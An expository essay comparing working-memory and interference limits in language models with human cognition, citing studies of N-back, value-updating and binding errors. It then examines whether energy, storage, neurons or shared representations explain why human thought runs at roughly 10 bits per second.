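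A low score may not reflect limited memory. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used positions on a grid instead of letters and asked models to compare each item with the one that came one, two or three back. In all three conditions, the models' preferences best matched a comparison with the previous item, so at two and three back they were doing an easier task than the one they had been given. Gong checked for this and found it in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at four back or more.

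### Old values that get in the way

Keeping track of a value that changes is a more practical test. For example, a patient's blood pressure might be 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 on discharge, and a model has to give the latest reading. Wang and Sun (2025) tested this in *Unable to Forget* with 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", whose values changed between 3 and 400 times in a mixed-up order. The models then had to give each category's last value.

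Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of updates doubled, and ended up near zero for many models. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. With more updates, the wrong answers came from further back, and eventually some models gave values that never appeared in the text.

To check that text length wasn't the cause, Wang and Sun held it constant and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but less than 5 per cent of the time when it had to report all 46. Reporting more categories also requires a longer answer, so the test doesn't completely isolate interference.

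In a cleaner comparison, Guo, Fang and colleagues (*When Context Changes*, 2026) changed one variable repeatedly and filled the rest of the text with unrelated lines. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters made mistakes after 64 old values, but got every prompt right when the text was the same length (320 lines) and had no old values. In 331 of 333 mistakes, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value of the right variable.

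Guo and colleagues explain this with a simple model that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. If the current value gets ten times as much attention as any single old one, its share is 91 per cent with one old value, 50 per cent with ten and 9 per cent with a hundred. From two old values to 32, each doubling lowers the share by between 12 and 17 percentage points, which is not far from the steady fall that Wang and Sun measured.

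In this task, attention does seem to be at fault. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, its attention was weighted more towards the old values than when it answered correctly, even though a classifier could still read the current value from its internal state. Moving attention to the current value raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42 to 89 per cent. The software that moved it had to work out the right answer beforehand, so this tests the cause but is not a practical remedy. The result is compatible with Gong's, because sharpening attention where it already points is different from moving it elsewhere. But it suggests that models fail for different reasons on different memory tasks.

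### Length and load in newer models

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models used a fact less reliably when it was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was near the beginning or end. In some cases, a model given documents with the fact in the middle did worse than it did with no documents.

Newer models handle the simple version of the updating task better. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o a variable with 256 old values and let it reason briefly, it still answered with an old value on 32 of 36 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

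The newest models they tested still did poorly on a harder version, which gave them logs of 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between 16 slots in a warehouse, and asked where things were at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though the output limit cut off nine of Opus's responses. Both got all 40 right when given the final state.

Guo and colleagues present this as a failure to use updated information, but it is also the five-ball problem with more places to track. If any error ruined the answer, one error in about 1,400 operations would be enough to produce GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The logs therefore don't show that old values still mislead the best models, which may just have lost track of where they were.

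On standard memory tests the best models do better than people. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave the same ten tasks to 50 people and nine models. These are the average scores on five of them:

| Task | People | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits repeated in order (at most 20) | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| Digits repeated in reverse (at most 20) | 5.9 | 9.1 | 20 |
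| N-back, one to three back | 87% | 72% | 93% |
| Words judged old or new before the third mistake (at most 100) | 34 | 42 | 100 |
| People whose current city is remembered as they move (at most 10) | 6.8 | 10 | 8.8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98 per cent on N-back. One Qwen3 model scored 0 per cent, which is far worse than guessing, so something other than memory must have gone wrong.

Llama 3 8B could repeat 20 digits in order but fewer than 10 backwards. De Langis and colleagues found the same gap in models from 2024, which could repeat 50 digits in order but often failed to reverse 15. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that the accuracy of 15 frontier models also drops sharply on reversed lists, but Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and several other models could reverse all 20 digits. Differences in list length, prompts or whether the models were allowed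 to reason could explain the conflict. At least the weaker models can store a list much more easily than they can manipulate it. People, by contrast, recall only about one digit fewer backwards than in order.

### The same curve from different causes

Gong's smaller experiments are a good reason to be careful about inferring a shared mechanism from shared errors. The sensitivity of an LSTM whose memory consisted of 32 numbers fell from 8.2 when N was 1 to 1.8 when N was 6, while that of an LSTM with 512 numbers stayed above 7.9 throughout. The small LSTM had too little memory. The one-layer transformer could access all the letters but had no good way to compare them. The pretrained models had enough layers, but other letters still interfered. All three get worse as N grows, so we can't infer from the decline which of these problems a model or a person has.

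Errors on lures are only slightly more informative, because any system that judges partly by familiarity will mistake recently seen letters for matches. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with human data and found that both answered "match" more often to lures than to ordinary non-matching letters. But in the two-back task the models also answered "match" to 33 per cent of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7 per cent for people, and they hardly distinguished lures from real matches. Hou and colleagues conclude that the shared lure effect does not establish a shared mechanism.

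Hou and colleagues' models were much less selective than Gong's, which answered "match" to only 4 per cent of ordinary letters. Gong gave the models the correct answers for earlier letters and adjusted each model's threshold for answering "match", while Hou and colleagues' models were given their own earlier answers. If the testing method changes the pattern this much, a resemblance to people on one version of the task is weak evidence of a shared working-memory limit.

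The direction of interference may differ too. In people, new information usually disrupts old information more than the reverse. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in 39 models, which were asked for either the first or the latest value of each category. After 300 values per category, the models got the first one right about 25 per cent of the time and the latest only 3 per cent. All 39 did better on the first value, though the difference was small for Claude Opus 4.5. The contrast with people is only suggestive, because Chattaraj and Raj took the human pattern from earlier studies and it depends on the task.

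Wang and Sun also rely on earlier work for their claim that people's accuracy levels off after a certain number of updates, while models keep getting worse. Psychologists attribute the levelling off to people actively dropping old values, which instructions to forget help them do. When Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget into the text, it hardly helped the models, and their errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. A fake exchange in which a user asked for the values so far and an assistant answered worked much better, apparently because it made the earlier text look like a finished task.

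Even with a human-sized memory, a language model can make different errors from people. Wang and colleagues had models write what they needed into four notes, a limit based on Cowan's estimate of human working-memory capacity, and then answer from the notes alone. This brought most of the models' digit spans much closer to human ones. But the models tended to reproduce the start of a list and drop the rest. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for people.

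The best case that people and models have something in common is that both have trouble selecting one item among similar ones. Keppel and Underwood's participants did worse once they had seen other letters, and Gong's models did better once the other letters were blurred. Both experiments changed the competing material itself, so they are better evidence than matching error rates. They support the idea of a common problem, but a brain and a transformer could still solve it, or fail to, in different ways.

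People and models also take the N-back test under very different conditions. A person sees each letter briefly and then has to remember it, while the model has the whole sequence in its input. People can compensate by rehearsing and grouping items. In the late 1970s a student known as S.F. practised for over 200 hours and raised his digit span from 7 to 79, mainly by treating groups of digits as running times. His span for letters stayed at about six, so he had learned a better way to group digits without enlarging his working memory. A model that can already repeat 50 digits needs a better way to ignore irrelevant letters, rather than rehearsal or grouping. The tiny two-layer transformers show that training can provide one.

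## Why human thought is slow and narrow

People can keep only a few items in working memory, follow one conversation at a party and work on one hard problem at a time. These limits may exist because the brain is short of energy, storage or neurons. Or they may be side effects of something useful, such as learning quickly, much as resource-rational analysis treats some mistakes as side effects of a good strategy. If a shortage causes the limits, we should find that the brain runs out of at least one of these resources.

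### Twenty watts

The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, according to *Information Thermodynamics*. The supercomputer that the Blue Brain Project uses for a "realistic" simulation of brain tissue draws about 400,000 watts.

The brain uses much of its energy for signaling. A neuron sends a spike by letting charged atoms flow through its membrane, and then has to pump them back. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated that in rodents, spikes use 47 per cent of the energy, their effects on the receiving neurons 34 per cent, and keeping neurons at their resting voltage 13 per cent.

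As Scientific American's *Earlier Model of Human Brain's Energy Usage Underestimated Its Efficiency* reported, the figure for spikes was too high. It was based on the assumption that a mammal's spike, like a squid's, moves about four times the minimum charge needed. In 2009 Henrik Alle, Arnd Roth and Jörg Geiger measured only about 1.3 times the minimum in rats. Later budgets put spikes at about a fifth of the total and the receiving side at about half.

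Spikes still use enough energy to limit how many the brain can produce. By a 2003 estimate that used the older figures for energy per spike, the cortex had enough energy for an average of one spike per neuron every six seconds, so only a small share of its neurons can be very active at once.

William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy budget differently in 2021. They estimated that the human cortex uses only about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts, 35 times as much, for communication. They counted combining a neuron's inputs as computation, and spikes and the release of chemical transmitters as communication. The ratio depends heavily on such choices, and receiving neurons account for a far larger share of Attwell and Laughlin's budget.

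Hard thinking uses little extra energy. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain busy with a task uses only about 5 per cent more energy than a resting one. For a brain that runs on 20 watts, that is one extra watt, or less than one dietary calorie an hour. So a lack of energy isn't why people stop after one hard problem. Energy may still have shaped the brain over millions of years, because extra neurons and connections take a lot of energy to maintain.

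### How close the brain is to the physical minimum

Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could power nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Levy and Calvert found that a neuron's computation is about 100 million times less efficient than the physical ideal.

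By contrast, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the Landauer limit for the whole brain at 2.37 watts and the brain's actual use for computing and communication at about 3 watts, which would make it 79 per cent efficient. But at the Landauer limit, 2.37 watts is enough to erase about 9 billion bits a second for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The paper gets such a high figure by treating each new stretch of a neuron's electrical waveform as information that replaces the previous stretch. Measurements of the information neurons pass to one another give roughly 2 bits per spike, so Levy and Calvert's large gap is much more plausible.

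Computer chips also use most of their energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. The addition uses some 200,000 times the Landauer minimum for erasing 32 bits. *Neuromorphic engineering* gives a ratio of a thousand to one between the energy for fetching a single byte from off-chip memory and the energy for computing. The ratio depends on the chip and on how far away the data is, but both figures are a reason to keep memory close to the part that computes, as a brain does with its synapses.

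### Room for fifty terabytes

The brain has plenty of storage. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a tiny piece of rat hippocampus and looked for pairs of synapses that joined the same axon to the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets the size of a synapse. The paired synapses were so similar that the researchers could distinguish about 26 sizes over the full range, which means a synapse could store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

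Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, round the capacity of a synapse up to 5 bits and multiply it by 10¹⁴ synapses, which gives about 50 terabytes. They call this a vast overestimate, since not every combination of synaptic strengths makes a working brain. Of what a brain needs to store, they estimate that the genome supplies at most 0.8 gigabytes. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would add less than 4 gigabytes. The brain seems to have about 10,000 times as much storage as it needs.

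The second estimate is less certain, because it assumes that people learn almost nothing without noticing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a calculation by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has already taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. That is 20 times the 50 terabytes, so a brain can't keep it all, but it could keep more than 4 gigabytes. Either way, a lack of synapses can't explain why working memory holds only a few items.

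### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second comes from measuring behaviour. They ask how uncertain we are about what a person will do in the next second, and subtract the uncertainty that remains once we know the task and everything the person has done so far:

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*).

*H* measures uncertainty in bits, *A* is the action and *C* is the context. *H*(*A*|*C*), the uncertainty about the action that remains once the context is known, is noise. For example, hitting a key in 91 milliseconds instead of 92 makes no difference to a typed page, so that variation doesn't count.

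A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits and the typist's rate would be nearly 48 bits per second. But English is very predictable. After "predictabl", hardly anyone needs to see the next letter. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and his results put English at about 1 bit per character. So the typist produces

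2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Typists also depend on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Markus Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings in the next second. That is the same estimate of about 10 bits per second, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain why human thought is slow. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹, or 2⁶⁵, arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a recent world record of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube and the rest turning it. Taking in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds is a rate of about 11.8 bits per second. If hands were the bottleneck, we would expect looking to take a much smaller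 share of the time.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

The rates differ by a factor of ten, so 10 bits per second is only a rough middle value. Zheng and Meister think the figure for speech is too high because it still includes some of the redundancy in language.

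The senses take in far more than the 10 bits per second of human thought. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so an eye's 6 million cones can transmit 1.6 billion, about 100 million times the rate of thought. The ratio is smaller if we measure at the optic nerve, whose million fibres can carry at most about 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar report another estimate of 10 million bits per second for the retina's output.

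Any system that picks out what matters has to discard most of its input, so a huge ratio of input to output isn't mysterious by itself. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, sorted pictures of 1.2 million bits each into 1,000 categories, and specifying one category takes 10 bits. It is stranger that people pick out what matters for only one task at a time.

### What the estimate leaves out

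Many people doubt the figure at first. Zheng and Meister argue that it holds even for some artists who can draw a city from memory after a single helicopter flight. Even 1,000 buildings, each correctly drawn in one of 1,000 styles, would come to 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits per second over a 45-minute flight. The objection that a glance at a room shows sharp detail everywhere is mistaken, because people see little detail or colour away from the centre of gaze. They don't notice this because they can always look again.

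The brain may take in more information than we are aware of. Zheng and Meister consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The lines the kittens saw spanned about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, and learning that perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a fair answer for the statistics of a scene, but it doesn't cover everything else an animal may learn without being able to report it.

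Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski make a better objection. As Xie and Alanwar report it, the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Suppose a cyclist adjusts 50 muscles ten times a second, each to one of four levels. If all the adjustments were independent, they would amount to 1,000 bits per second. They matter to the task, since the cyclist would fall off without them. Real adjustments depend on one another and on the wobble they correct, so the true rate is lower, but nobody has measured it.

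Zheng and Meister calculated one information rate for an animal's movement, using published data on how a tethered fly twists when its surroundings rotate. The rate was 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in the fly's visual system transmits about the same kind of motion. A free fly controls more than one kind of movement, so this is weak evidence about flight and even weaker evidence about cyclists. Sauerbrei accepted the case for conscious tasks when he spoke to The New York Times (2024), and their estimate for humans is best read as a limit on those tasks.

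There could also be a faster stream of thought that never reaches the mouth or hands. Elon Musk has said that people communicate too slowly with their fingers and that his company Neuralink should fix this with a direct link to the brain. Zheng and Meister predict that he would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so he could just use a telephone. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, largely agrees, but notes that every existing estimate comes from people using their ordinary bodies, so the speed of any inner stream is still unknown. Brain implants haven't settled the question, since the speech implant that Zheng and Meister cite reached 62 words a minute, half the speed of their typist.

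### Neurons to spare

When two signals arrive close together and each needs its own response, people delay the second response until they have dealt with the first. Chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time, even though considering a hundred at once would help them win many more games.

A lack of neurons is unlikely to explain why human thought is slow and narrow. Zheng and Meister point to a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that makes simple decisions much as monkeys do. Hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. The artificial neural network AlexNet had 650,000 units, about as many as there are neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly can fly, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies.

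Unreliable neurons are a poor explanation too. A single fibre of the optic nerve can signal an event to within a millisecond, so the brain probably doesn't need thousands of neurons for one job just to average out their noise. The brain also doesn't seem to keep many spare copies, since a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in one part of the visual field.

Zheng and Meister suggest that the first brains steered animals towards food. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction, so one decision at a time was enough, and human thought inherited this limit. Jiang adds a reason for the slow pace. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki suggests that muscles determine this timing, because muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals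 and a command is useful only if it arrives when the muscle can respond.

This helps explain how serial thought began, but not why people still can't plan several things at once, even though they would gain so much from it. Meister told Scientific American that this is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about."

### Why sharing makes tasks collide

Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen proposed in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021) that people can't do certain tasks at the same time because the tasks use the same internal representations. On their account, the tasks share representations because sharing speeds up learning.

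The Stroop effect is a simple example. In the original experiment, as Xie and Alanwar recount, people took 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares, but 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 words that spelled other colours. Reading the word and naming its ink colour both end in saying a colour word, so the two answers compete. Children who can't read yet show little of this slowdown.

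Tasks can also collide when they seem to have nothing in common:

1. A person reads words aloud, which links written words to speech.
2. The same person presses a button for each colour, which links colours to the hand. The two tasks use different inputs and different responses.
3. But the person has also learned to name colours, and this links the same representation of colour to speech.
4. If the person tries to read and press buttons together, the colour that should guide the hand also activates a spoken colour word, which interferes with reading.

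Suppose a brain has to learn all 100 tasks that link one of 10 kinds of input to one of 10 kinds of response. If the tasks share representations, the brain needs to learn only 20 of them, 10 for inputs and 10 for responses, and practice on any task helps with many others. But every input then leads to every response, so no two tasks can run at once without interference. If each task has a separate pathway, the brain has to train 100 pathways, but it can run ten tasks at once as long as no two share an input or a response.

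Musslick, Andrew Saxe and colleagues, including Cohen, tested this with simulated networks in 2017. They varied how much the tasks overlapped inside the network at the start, then trained the networks on single tasks. Networks with more overlap learned faster but did worse at performing two tasks at once. Samuel Feng and colleagues had found in 2014 that with even modest overlap, only a few tasks can run together, however large the network is. This would explain why having billions of neurons doesn't let people do many tasks at once.

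The theory predicts that people who practise two tasks together will gradually separate them. In 2015 Kelly Garner and Paul Dux trained people to do two tasks at once and scanned their brains before and after. The tasks' patterns of brain activity diverged most in the people who improved most. This is good evidence for the theory, though the study covered only simple laboratory tasks.

### Red squares and green circles

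The same reasoning applies to objects. A brain that can recognize 10 colours and 10 shapes could have a separate unit for each of the 100 combinations. With one unit for each colour and one for each shape, it would need only 20, and it could recognize a purple star the first time it saw one.

This fails when several objects appear together. A red square and a green circle activate "red", "green", "square" and "circle", and so do a green square and a red circle. Psychologists call this the binding problem. With three colours and three shapes there are 6 ways to pair them, and with five of each there are 120. One solution is to attend to one object at a time, which is slow.

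In *No Coincidence, George* (2021), Steven Frankland, Cohen and colleagues argued that this is why people can handle only a few items at once in so many different tasks. The title refers to George Miller, who suspected that the number seven kept appearing in his data by coincidence. People make the errors that the theory predicts. In 1982, Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed coloured letters to people who were busy with another task. They often reported the colour of one letter with the shape of another, and were confident that they had seen the combination.

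In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (2024), Declan Campbell and colleagues looked for the same errors in vision-language models, which take in both images and text. The models could easily find an object with a unique colour. When the target differed from the other objects only in its combination of colour and shape, they got worse as the picture became more crowded. They also miscounted groups of more than a few objects, as people do when they have no time to count. When the models described a scene, the number of errors depended on how many chances there were to swap features between objects, and the number of objects alone didn't explain it. This result is the most informative, because almost any weakness would make a model worse on crowded pictures.

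These were models such as GPT-4o, and their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. A model that reasons before it answers can go through a picture object by object, which should prevent many binding errors, though it takes longer. Binding may not be the cause of the errors that remain. Xie and Alanwar report that vision-language models still fail simple visual questions and often answer without using the image.

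### Short wires

Connecting distant neurons requires long axons, which take up space and use energy. *Beyond scaling* argues that in large brains the resources needed for communication grow faster than those needed for computation, and compares this to attention in a transformer, where the work grows with the square of the text's length.

In 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues tested how such constraints affect a neural network. They placed the 100 units of a recurrent network at fixed points in an imaginary box and trained it to remember a goal and then choose the move towards it. Each connection carried a penalty that grew with its strength and length, and also depended on how well it fitted into the network's overall communication. For comparison, they trained other networks with a penalty on strength alone.

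The networks with the distance penalty came to resemble brains in several ways. They formed clusters of closely connected units with a few links between them, and units with similar functions ended up near one another. Many units responded to a mixture of the goal and the available choices, as neurons in the prefrontal cortex do. The networks also solved the task with less activity. One kind of pressure was enough to produce all these features, so they may not need separate explanations. But each network learned only one task, and the experiment didn't test whether short wiring makes it harder to do two things at once.

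### Scarce energy or scarce practice

Scarcity of energy and space is a good explanation for how the brain is built, including its rare spikes and short connections. It also forces trade-offs, which *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studies in movement. An axon twice as thick carries signals about twice as fast and can fire about twice as often, but takes up the space of four thin ones. Filling the same space with thin axons instead therefore lets a nerve carry about twice as much information per second, but each signal takes about twice as long to arrive.

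Multitasking limits and binding errors seem better explained by a trade-off between sharing representations to learn and separating them to do several things at once than by a shortage of neurons. Spare neurons alone may not let a brain have both kinds of representation. A computer can start a second copy of a program, but brains have no known way to copy a skill from one group of neurons to another, so each copy would need its own training. On this view, the limit is practice, and grandmasters examine one line of play at a time because they have had only enough practice to learn chess once.

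This is a plausible extension of Musslick and Cohen's argument, but nobody has tested it on chess. Nobody has derived the figure of 10 bits per second either, whether from shared representations, energy or anything else. A brain with the same trade-offs might run at 100 bits per second, and we don't know why ours doesn't.
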